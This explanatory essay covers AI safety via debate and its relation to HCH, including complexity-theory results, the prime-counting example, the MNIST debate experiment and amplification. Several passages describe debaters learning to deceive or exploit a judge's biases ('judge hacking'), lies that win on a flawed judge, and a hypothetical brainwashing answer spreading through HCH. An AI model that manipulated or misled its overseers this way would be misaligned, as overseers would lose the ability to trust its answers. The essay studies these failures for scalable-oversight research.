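# What AI debate converges to: the judge's idealized reflective verdict and its relation to HCH

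## The debate game, the judge, and what a ceiling on the verdict means

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Since then, researchers have disagreed about what kind of answer wins when both sides play as well as the rules permit. It might be one the judge could never have reached, or the one she would have reached if she could have thought for long enough.

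The debate proposal addresses a problem in supervising AI systems. A person can train a system by demonstrating the behaviour she wants, for instance by labelling images, and having the system imitate her. If she can't do the task but can recognise a good result, she can judge the system's attempts instead. Irving and colleagues' example is a robot doing a backflip, which few people could steer by hand but anyone can score. Both approaches fail when the behaviour is too complicated to judge even when she sees it, or when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for her to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's summary of the proposal, gives the examples of systems that work in computer security or coordinate a large set of industrial robots. A second system could point out flaws, but its criticism may be just as hard to judge and may itself be flawed. In a debate, the systems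 continue this exchange until they reach a point the person can decide.

The wider problem is called scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) describe the usual formal version, in which a function *f* encodes what people truly want in each situation, and an AI can compute *f* but people cannot. One example is choosing an action whose effects depend on long-term planning. Automatic tests do not remove the difficulty, because many tasks have a subjective or fuzzy description. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that these tasks require some human judgment, yet even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly.

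### The rules, and one exchange

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

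The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. The debates are mainly for training. Afterwards, a system can stop at step 2 and answer without debating, so we are mainly interested in the opening answers that debaters learn to give.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argue over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, which tells the judge little because she cannot see whether a better destination exists. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of this, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues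 until one debater expects that nothing more it can say will change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because she could have felt certain after Bob's opening and again after the passport objection, each time unaware of a fact that mattered.

The debate leaves out most of what bears on the question, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and needs no passport for an American. The full reason for the right answer is a tree that contains every point, every reply to it, and every reply to those. The tree grows exponentially. With ten possible replies at each turn, six turns give a million different debates, and the judge sees only one of them.

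One line can stand in for the tree because each debater chooses the strongest reply it has. If Bob had a stronger reply than the expedited passport, Bob would have used it, so the judge can take that reply as evidence that Bob's other replies are no stronger. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best move depends on a vast tree of continuations. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's move, but she can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

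This only works if debaters stick to their original claims. If Alice answers Bali with "wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should win because she has conceded that Alaska loses to Bali, even though Hawaii may well beat both. By the same logic, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Both rules would feel odd in a conversation between people, who learn from each other and change their minds.

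### Optimal play and the limit of training

A single line of debate is good evidence only when both debaters are strong, so the theory starts from optimal play, in which each debater uses the best strategy against the opponent's best reply. Irving and colleagues mostly refer to Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. That term also covers versions of the game in which both debaters speak at once.

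In a two-round version of the vacation debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge picks one. Assume that the judge can rank any two destinations when she sees them side by side. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can win by naming a better one, so under optimal play Alice names the best place. The judge therefore picks the destination she would prefer to every other, even though she compares only two.

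But the equilibrium answer is only the top of the judge's own ranking. Truth affects the game only through her verdicts, so the answer is only as reliable as they are. Irving and colleagues therefore rest the method on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim to be tested separately for each kind of question and judge.

No real system will play perfectly, but the equilibrium is still useful to study because it shows which way training pushes the debaters. A debate can go wrong because one debater missed an objection or was much weaker than the other, and more training should make such errors rarer. More training does not help with errors caused by the game itself. If some false answer has no refutation that the judge would accept, stronger debaters will find that answer more reliably, and the method will get worse as the systems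 get better.

There is little theory on whether training would reach optimal play in debate. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that it had no guarantee that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would do so. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

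Most earlier theory assumes the debaters know the judge's standard. Lechner and colleagues instead model debaters who have to learn it from her verdicts, so a winning strategy may exist that the debaters cannot find. In some of their cases, adversarial debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a constant number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. For every constant *d* above 1, they construct problems in which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a faultless judge, but *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. These results concern how debaters reach a correct answer and do not settle which answer a given human judge's equilibrium would favour.

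### A scale for difficulty

Arguments about that answer draw heavily on computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The field treats polynomial growth, such as *n* or *n*², as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as hopeless. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Five classes of problem matter for debate.

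P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is deciding whether two whole numbers have a common factor larger than 1. Euclid's method of repeated division does this quickly even for very long numbers.

NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Sudoku on grids of any size is an example. Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, but nearly all theorists believe it is. Aaronson remarks that if the two were equal, it would be as if anyone who can appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

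PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players take turns claiming cells on a board. A game cannot have more moves than the board has cells, so a program can play one game to the end, note the result, erase the moves and try the next. The search may take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs little memory because the program reuses the same space for each game.

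EXP allows exponential time. Its standard example is chess on an *n* by *n* board. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a game may run for exponentially many moves, and the Hex trick of storing a whole game in a small amount of memory no longer works.

NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Even writing a solution down may take that long. For example, suppose a huge road network is described only by a short program that computes whether a road joins any two towns. Deciding whether some route passes through every town exactly once is a problem in NEXP, and the route would be exponentially longer than the program.

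Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists expect each class to be strictly larger than the one before, but they have proved only that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP.

The debate literature uses these classes as analogies for human ability. P stands for what a person can work out directly, and NP for what she can recognise once someone shows it to her. Irving and colleagues place debate at PSPACE by modelling the judge as a fast algorithm, and they say that the comparison is only an analogy. A class describes how the difficulty of a well-defined problem grows with the size of its instances, whereas a human judge faces a single, often vague question and makes mistakes.

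The analogy may also mislead about the debaters. Lechner and colleagues argue that no physical computer, however advanced, is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems, and that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, the gap between debater and judge is more like the gap between an expert and a layperson than the gap between two complexity classes.

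### Three ceilings

Whether debate takes a judge beyond her own ability depends on which of three ceilings we use to define that ability. The *unaided* ceiling is what she could produce alone with ordinary effort. The *reflection* ceiling is what she could find by thinking long and carefully, without help from a stronger mind. The *endorsement* ceiling is the best answer she would accept after full reflection, wherever it came from. It can be higher than the reflection ceiling because people can endorse many answers they would never have found.

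Suppose the judge wants to drive through forty towns and return home by the shortest route. In an evening with a map, she sketches a tour of 5,000 kilometres. After a year of work, she has shortened it to 4,400. A debater then presents a tour of 4,100. The judge adds up the distances, checks that it visits every town, and accepts it. She would not have found it herself in a lifetime, because forty towns allow about 10⁴⁶ tours. Here the unaided ceiling is 5,000 kilometres, the reflection ceiling is 4,400, and the endorsement ceiling is 4,100 or less.

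Suppose the rival debater offers 3,900 kilometres by way of a mountain track. The judge likes the number and awards the win. Given another day, she would have remembered that her car cannot manage the track. Her verdict differs from the one she would endorse on reflection, and a skilled debater could use that difference to do harm. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses the term "judge hacking" for systems that learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases.

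To pass the endorsement ceiling, a debate would therefore have to settle on an answer that the judge would reject after thinking everything through. The answer may be right and her most careful judgment wrong, or the debaters may have fooled her. She cannot use her own judgment to tell these cases apart, because its reliability is in question.

The height of the reflection ceiling depends on how much reflection one allows. In a year, the judge can find a tour of 4,400 kilometres. With unlimited time, she could check all 10⁴⁶ tours and find the shortest, which would eliminate the debater's advantage. So the claim that debate beats "human reasoning" can be true if the reasoning is limited to a year but false if it is idealised. The usual idealisation is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

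We can now ask which answer optimal play selects and how it compares with the judge's reflective verdict, the one she would give after as much careful reflection as the question needs. One view is that debate exceeds human reasoning. Irving and colleagues hypothesised that optimal play yields honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", which at the least means beyond the unaided ceiling. The case for a stronger claim is that the debaters do the searching. As *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) puts it, the judge only has to adjudicate between competing solutions and need not solve the problem. If recognising a good argument is much easier than finding one, debate could reach answers that no feasible amount of slow thinking would turn up.

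The rival view is that debate only reproduces a human's best slow thinking. On this view, a statement has only the weight the judge gives it. If she had time to consider every argument and reply, one small step at a time, she would come across the same statements and weigh them the same way. The debaters therefore save her an enormous amount of time but don't lead her to any conclusion she couldn't have reached alone. Some would welcome this. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that HCH is a potential gold standard for very good answers, and that a proof that debate approximates it would give some assurance about what debate accomplishes. The essay leaves open both whether HCH deserves to be the standard and whether debate approximates it.

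## 2012–2016: A human's considered judgment defined as a tree of consultations

Before HCH, Paul Christiano tried to write down a goal that an AI could pursue without disaster. Nobody can list everything people value, so he used an approach called indirect normativity, a name he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* (2022) describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

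Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into an exact definition. He summarised it on the forum LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where he and his readers discussed how it would work:

1. Take brain scans of one person and find a mathematical model that explains them.
2. Imagine the modelled person at a computer with unlimited power. She can run anything she likes, including simulations of colleagues.
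3. When she has worked out what matters, she outputs a number.
4. The AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

The number can depend on the AI's conduct because she has enough computing power to simulate the AI and reward it accordingly.

Nobody has to run this computation. The AI only needs to reason about its result, much as we can be fairly sure, without simulating anyone, that the person would not reward torture. One commenter doubted that an AI could do the same. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover them, it would still specify the same number. We would still expect torture to score badly, but the AI could not work that out from the definition. The reply was that the AI could draw on people's understanding of one another by asking them. The commenter then wondered how we would answer,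 since we can't formally define "torture".

Christiano claimed that the definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

Many of the objections on LessWrong concerned the person at the computer. Someone shut in a box for life to settle a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she would probably first build herself a pleasant environment and a community to work with. But she might pursue pleasure and put off the question indefinitely, or her early choices about the environment might change her character. Christiano himself pointed out that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change her views on how much hypothetical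 people matter. Longer deliberation therefore makes it less certain that her conclusions are still the ones we wanted.

### From one long thinker to many short ones

Christiano's next version, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, does not require anyone to think for very long. He observes that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others, so he would like to know the right answers to those first. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the crew's competence, which in turn depends on each member of the crew.

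He defines his considered judgment on a question as the answer he would give after working on it for a few days with all the normal tools and an oracle. The oracle immediately tells him his considered judgment on any other question, defined in the same way.

In January 2016, Paul Christiano gave a similar definition the name HCH. He reposted it on LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In the definition, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Asking the machine is like asking a copy of himself who has the same machine.

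Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had "plenty of problems". In another version of the text, *Humans consulting HCH* on the website Arbital, he called it a "pretty problematic model" that had few rivals at the time.

HCH gives the reflection ceiling a definite form. Every thought in HCH is one that Hugh would have, given some question and some earlier answers. If no copy of Hugh would think of an idea, it never enters the process, even if Hugh would have recognised its merit at once.

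### How the consultations end, and what they cost

If Hugh sends his question to the machine unchanged, the copy of him that receives it does the same, and nobody ever works on it. Richard Kennaway raised this problem in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*. He also asked how the last copy in the chain, who must answer without help, could behave differently from the others.

Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that Hugh can answer a question himself if he is able to, and otherwise split it into parts, consult the machine on each and combine the results. To prove a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might decide that three smaller results would be enough and ask for each one separately. The copy working on the first might split it again, until some copy sees a proof and passes it back up. Hugh can note how many times he has already divided a question, so that a copy can tell when it is going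 in circles. A copy can also report that it made no progress. The process is wasteful, because copies in different branches may prove the same result thousands of times without knowing it.

To see the size of such a process, give each copy one hour and ten subquestions, and stop four levels below the first Hugh. The flight question might then divide like this:

| Level | Copies of Hugh | One of the questions at this level |
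|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | How long will the flight take? |
| 1 | 10 | How competent is the crew? |
| 2 | 100 | How competent is the first officer? |
| 3 | 1,000 | How well does she work when tired? |
| 4 | 10,000 | How much did she sleep last night? |

The total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work, although nobody thinks for more than an hour. The 10,000 copies at the bottom level do nine-tenths of the work and have nobody to consult. The first Hugh receives all their work as ten answers, which he must read and combine within his own hour.

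A commenter called cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each copy has a day and can make ten queries. Each extra level makes such a tree about ten times larger. If the top counts as one of the ten levels, the copies' time adds up to 1,111,111,111 days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic.

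"HCH" is therefore a family of processes. Rafael Harth, also in the comments, labels each member by the human and the time each copy has to think. Anyone who claims that debate reaches HCH needs to specify both, and also the depth if the tree is finite. A debate could easily outperform a tree of 11,111 hours but fall short of one that runs for three million years.

Kennaway argued that if Hugh only ever asks the machine about smaller questions, he gets the answer he would have reached unaided, only sooner. This is close to the view that debate merely reproduces a person's best slow thinking. But Hugh working alone for five and a half years would remember what he had learned, while each copy starts afresh, so Hugh and the copies could reach different answers.

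### Weak and strong HCH

Shimi explains in *Epistemology of HCH* that the 2016 definition is now called weak HCH because Christiano extended it in the post *Strong HCH*. Questions and answers are short texts in weak HCH, but in strong HCH they can also contain pointers, which refer to a larger stored text or to another part of the computation.

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a 900-page contract contradicts itself. In weak HCH, Hugh cannot receive the contract because it doesn't fit into the question. In strong HCH, the question contains the contract's address. Hugh can give his copies the addresses of sections to compare without reading them himself. The copies divide the work further until each copy at the bottom compares two pages. There are 404,550 pairs of pages, so with ten subquestions per copy the tree needs six levels below the top.

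Pointers to other parts of the computation help in a similar way. Each copy can still read only as much as one person can in an hour, but it can pass on the address of a longer result, and another copy can look up the part it needs. Later authors tried to measure how much this adds in terms of complexity classes.

### Versions that someone could build

No one can build HCH, since that would take a perfect imitation of a person and perhaps infinitely many copies of it. Christiano defined three versions that start from something we might actually have.

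Given a prediction algorithm P, HCH-P's answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH-P. Training can approach HCH-P in rounds, with P first learning to predict the human working alone, then the human with help from the first predictor, and so on. Harth notes that reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds. HCH-P differs from P's prediction of HCH, and Christiano expected HCH-P to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to implement.

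Max-HCH starts from a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to earn high scores. The algorithm looks for the output that a human will rate highest after consulting max-HCH. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano compared this with a system that looks for the output HCH itself would rate highest. He thought the second system much more likely to produce good actions, but conventional methods can't train it because nobody can obtain HCH's scores.

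HCH-market replaces the algorithm with a market. Participants estimate what a human will say after consulting the market, and the market's estimate serves as the answer.

None of the three can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market behind it. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but his intuition was that max-HCH probably could be and the other two probably could not. He gave no reason, but an example suggests one. Suppose P can find a tumour on a scan that every doctor would miss. HCH-P still has to predict what the doctor would say, so its answer may never mention the tumour. Max-HCH can propose the diagnosis and earn a high score if the doctor, with help, comes to accept it.

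This difference matters for debate, because debaters also search for statements that win a human's approval. HCH and HCH-P are closer to the reflection ceiling because they depend on what the human would say. Max-HCH can use answers she would never have found, which brings it closer to the endorsement ceiling. But it can also find answers that she would approve only because of her mistakes.

Christiano was equally unsure whether these systems would keep reflecting the human's judgment. If the human is more guarded, the systems are more likely to serve her interests but can do less. For example, if she rejects every argument she can't check, she is harder to manipulate but loses any good answer that depends on such an argument. He left open whether a prudent human could be guarded enough without making the systems much less capable.

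### More than one HCH

The definition of HCH can also have more than one solution. Let *M* stand for a machine that assigns an answer to every question, and let *F*(*M*) stand for the answers Hugh gives when he can consult *M*. HCH is then a machine for which *F*(*M*) = *M*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Some ways of behaving on Hugh's part allow many fixed points, and others allow none:

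- If Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, every possible machine is a fixed point, including one that answers every question with nonsense.
- If Hugh asks the machine a yes-or-no question and reports the opposite, neither answer is consistent. A fixed point exists only if the machine can answer at random. If it says yes with probability *p*, then *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* is one half.

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it worried that some fixed points might be strange. Suppose the machine answers every question with the same "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its reader into repeating it. Hugh reads the text and repeats it, so the machine imitates him perfectly and satisfies the definition. No copy of Hugh had to invent the text, because each one got it from the next. In cousin_it's other example, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody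 can communicate the proof.

Christiano agreed, replying that if the chains of consultation can go on forever, even a complete description of the human does not determine a unique HCH. If a bad solution exists, he said, someone has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method finding the right one without that work.

The finite tree in the table avoids this difficulty. The 10,000 copies at the bottom answer on their own, their answers determine what the 1,000 above them say, and so on up to the top. A given Hugh can therefore produce only one result, apart from any chance in his own behaviour. A harmful text could still spread, but some copy would first have to write it. An unlimited tree has no bottom level to start from, and cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation would find the right fixed point. The same question applies to the claim that debate converges to HCH.

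### Three ways to read HCH

Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing HCH is. Shimi describes three useful readings and rules out a fourth, that HCH explains a natural phenomenon. Nobody has a set of enlightened judgments to check HCH against, the way scientists can check a theory of lightning by observing lightning.

On one reading, HCH is a philosophical abstraction meant to make the vague idea of enlightened judgment precise enough to help align a question-answering system. We test HCH against our intuitions, for example that enlightened judgment should consider many perspectives and not change without new information.

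Shimi illustrates this kind of test with Joe Collman's argument about debate. A judge who wants the best for the world may care more about which verdict would do the most good than about the question in front of her. If one debater answers a minor question correctly and the other offers a cure for a cancer, she has reason to reward the second, because her verdict trains future systems to offer such information. An altruistic Hugh might similarly ignore the question and answer a more important one. If so, HCH violates the intuition that an enlightened judgment about a question should answer that question.

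HCH can also serve as an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a philosophical ideal but less concrete than a training method. Shimi contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. That definition gives no instructions for building a system. HCH describes a structure that engineers can try to approximate, and debate is one such attempt. On this reading, researchers assume that HCH is what we want and ask how closely a real system can approach it and what trade-offs that requires.

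Finally, researchers can treat HCH as a model of computation, like the idealised computers of complexity theory, and ask which problems it can solve. They replace Hugh with an algorithm or with an oracle that has stated properties. This makes proofs possible but leaves out much of what made HCH attractive. Christiano relied on a human who is "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable", and Shimi thinks these words may be as hard to formalise as good judgment itself.

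Abram Demski took the computational approach by modelling HCH as a bounded reflective oracle, a formal device that can answer questions about its own behaviour by sometimes answering at random. He compared it with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with proven guarantees of rationality. He found no reason to expect HCH to satisfy those guarantees by default, but suggested that it might satisfy some of them if the human eventually noticed and corrected any Dutch book against HCH, which is a set of bets that HCH would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss.

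## 2018: Debate is proposed and compared with amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, which trains an AI on answers that a human assembles from the AI's own answers to smaller questions. Amplification aims at something close to HCH, so comparing it with debate also gives a first comparison between debate and HCH. The comparison starts from a theorem about how much a limited judge can decide when two strong debaters argue before her.

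### The PSPACE theorem

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a function *H*. It takes a question *q* and the debaters' statements, runs in polynomial time, and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Alice tries to get *H* to return 1 and Bob tries to get it to return 0, both with unlimited computing power.

If nobody argues, the answer is *H*(*q*), and *H* can settle only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement *x*, she needs to find an *x* that *H* accepts, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there exists". *H* can then settle problems in NP, because Alice finds the solution and *H* only has to check it. If Bob may then reply with *y*, *H* must accept Alice's statement whatever Bob replies, which adds ∀, "for all".

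| Statements before the verdict | Alice wins under optimal play if | Class | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P | Imitating human answers |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Earning human approval |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, one level above NP | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

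The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result already shows that every PSPACE problem can be expressed as a quantified Boolean formula.

*Debate is efficient with your time* sketches why such a formula exists. Suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory. Its memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, so the computer must finish within that many steps or loop forever. Alice claims that the computer will answer "yes".

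1. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the run.
2. Bob picks the half that he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through that half, and Bob picks again.
4. After about 100 rounds, only one step is left, and *H* checks whether the first state leads to the second.

If Alice's claim is true, she can give the real states and every step will be correct. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob can keep picking a false half until he reaches a single wrong step. Debate with such a judge can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program can play out every possible debate one at a time and reuse the memory, as it would for Hex.

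If PSPACE is larger than P, the result means that debate can answer questions far beyond what *H* can answer unaided. Debate still doesn't exceed unlimited reflection, because *H* could reach the same answers in exponential time by working through every branch itself.

Two assumptions limit how much this tells us about people. First, we choose *H* to suit the problem, which we can't do with a human judge. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes judges "limited but free of error". Second, the framework assumes that the honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras identify this as a limitation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

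*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge, *H*, can decide a debate by reading very few bits. Alice ends the debate by writing out every step of the calculation *H* would need to reach a verdict, and Bob either accepts it or points to a wrong step. *H* reads only Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of *m* steps, this takes log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps, and the whole verdict depends on *H* getting those bits right. Apart from a technical allowance for precomputed help, the problems a judge can settle by reading a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE.

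### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers with up to *n* bits, and the best known method for counting the primes among them exactly takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice claims 19. In each round, Alice divides the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half with the false count.

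| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge checks six small sums and whether one number, 57, is prime. Since 57 equals 3 × 19, Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have found it there too. So under optimal play, Alice says 18 at the start. For numbers up to a billion, the debate would need about 30 rounds.

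Now suppose the judge thinks 57 is prime but is right about every other number. The true answer loses, because Bob can lead the debate to 57, where an honest Alice has to say "not prime" and the judge disagrees. Alice's optimal answer is 19, which wins because it is the count of numbers that *this judge* would call prime.

As in the vacation debate, optimal play finds the answer that wins under the judge's verdicts, and that answer may not be true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) distinguishes a debate's value from its "debate error". The value is the expected payoff, which is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and a debate is said to promote truth if this error is zero whenever both sides play optimally.

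The optimum can differ from the judge's reflective verdict in the same way. With a minute and a pencil, she would divide 57 by 3 and conclude that there are 18 primes. But a tree of copies of her, each answering at a glance, would also count 19, so debate and that version of HCH can agree and both be wrong. We could fix this error by letting debaters show a factorisation. Alice would write "57 = 3 × 19", the judge would check the multiplication, and 18 would win. In episode 16 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Irving described the goal of his research as a protocol that gives us good answers "that we endorse after reflection". Optimal play reaches that goal only if the judge's final checks agree with what she would conclude on reflection.

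Irving later proposed a protocol meant to tolerate some bad checks in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore overwrite the human's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if her argument survives every such change.

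Suppose that in the prime debate Bob may overwrite one answer out of 64. Alice can no longer defend an exact count, since changing one answer changes the total, but she can defend "between 16 and 20". This avoids a false count but gives a vaguer answer. A commenter worried that on some questions Alice could defend very little, because if Bob can choose which answers to overwrite after seeing the question, he can use all his overwrites on the few that matter. The post also warns that trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people get wrong unusually often.

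### Go, where the last check is sound

Irving and colleagues' hopeful example is Go, where a novice who can't judge the moves can still count the final score. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing itself, and they see it as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

This is good evidence that a weak check at the end of a game can train very strong players. It is weaker evidence about human judgment, because the score defines who wins at Go, so a novice who counts it correctly can't be wrong about the winner. A judge who hears the last argument about an economic policy can still reach the wrong verdict.

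Go also shows what should happen when a question is too deep for the debate. Suppose debaters may make only 100 moves. Alice can claim that the game will take too long to resolve, then play to prolong it. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her; otherwise, her admission of ignorance was justified. So the optimal answer to some questions is "we can't tell". The judge has to be strict about accepting this answer, because otherwise debaters could win every debate by admitting ignorance.

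Irving and colleagues also tried a game with people in all three roles. The debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. They argue in ordinary language, and each may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of one pixel. Alice reveals it, and as in Go, the judge can hardly get this last check wrong. The honest debater usually won in informal games, but Irving and colleagues left formal tests for later.

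### The MNIST experiment, where it is not

In their machine experiment, Irving and colleagues used a judge that makes mistakes, a small neural network. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, to recognise a digit from six random pixels of its ink in one version and four in another.

In the debate, two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They announced their digits and then took turns revealing pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose pixels that helped its case. The judge then decided which of the two digits looked more likely. The programs chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so they played close to optimally. For each image, the honest program had to win against all nine false digits.

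| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not tied to one digit | Honest side wins, liar tied to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The paper's headline result is that debate raises the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The middle column of results is a fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. About half of the six-pixel gain and two-thirds of the four-pixel gain come from making the liar commit to one digit, which supports the rule that debaters must stick to their original claims. The honest side also did better when it moved second, winning 68.4% of four-pixel games without commitment, compared with 51.0% when it moved first.

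Debate clearly took this judge past its unaided ceiling. We can't learn about the reflection ceiling from this experiment, because the judge would never see the full image however long it thought. Irving and colleagues had no systems that could think better than people about such questions, so they deliberately gave the debaters more information instead.

With six pixels and a committed liar, a lie still won on about 11% of images. The successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. An honest debater therefore can't prove that a digit is not an 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

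So a refutation existed, but the debaters could not express it within the game. Better debaters would not have helped, since these were already close to optimal. The search found the judge's weak spots and exploited them repeatedly.

### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe amplification as a repeated process:

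1. A human receives a question and asks the AI some subquestions.
2. The AI answers them, and the human combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The AI trains to produce that combined answer directly.
4. The human repeats the process with the improved AI.

At first the AI answers at random, so the human can answer only the questions she could answer alone. The AI learns to answer those, and with its help she can answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns in turn. To save her time, another model learns to imitate her part. If all goes well, the final system approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the human, like the 11,111-hour tree but larger. It doesn't have to reason the way the tree does, because training discards the intermediate steps.

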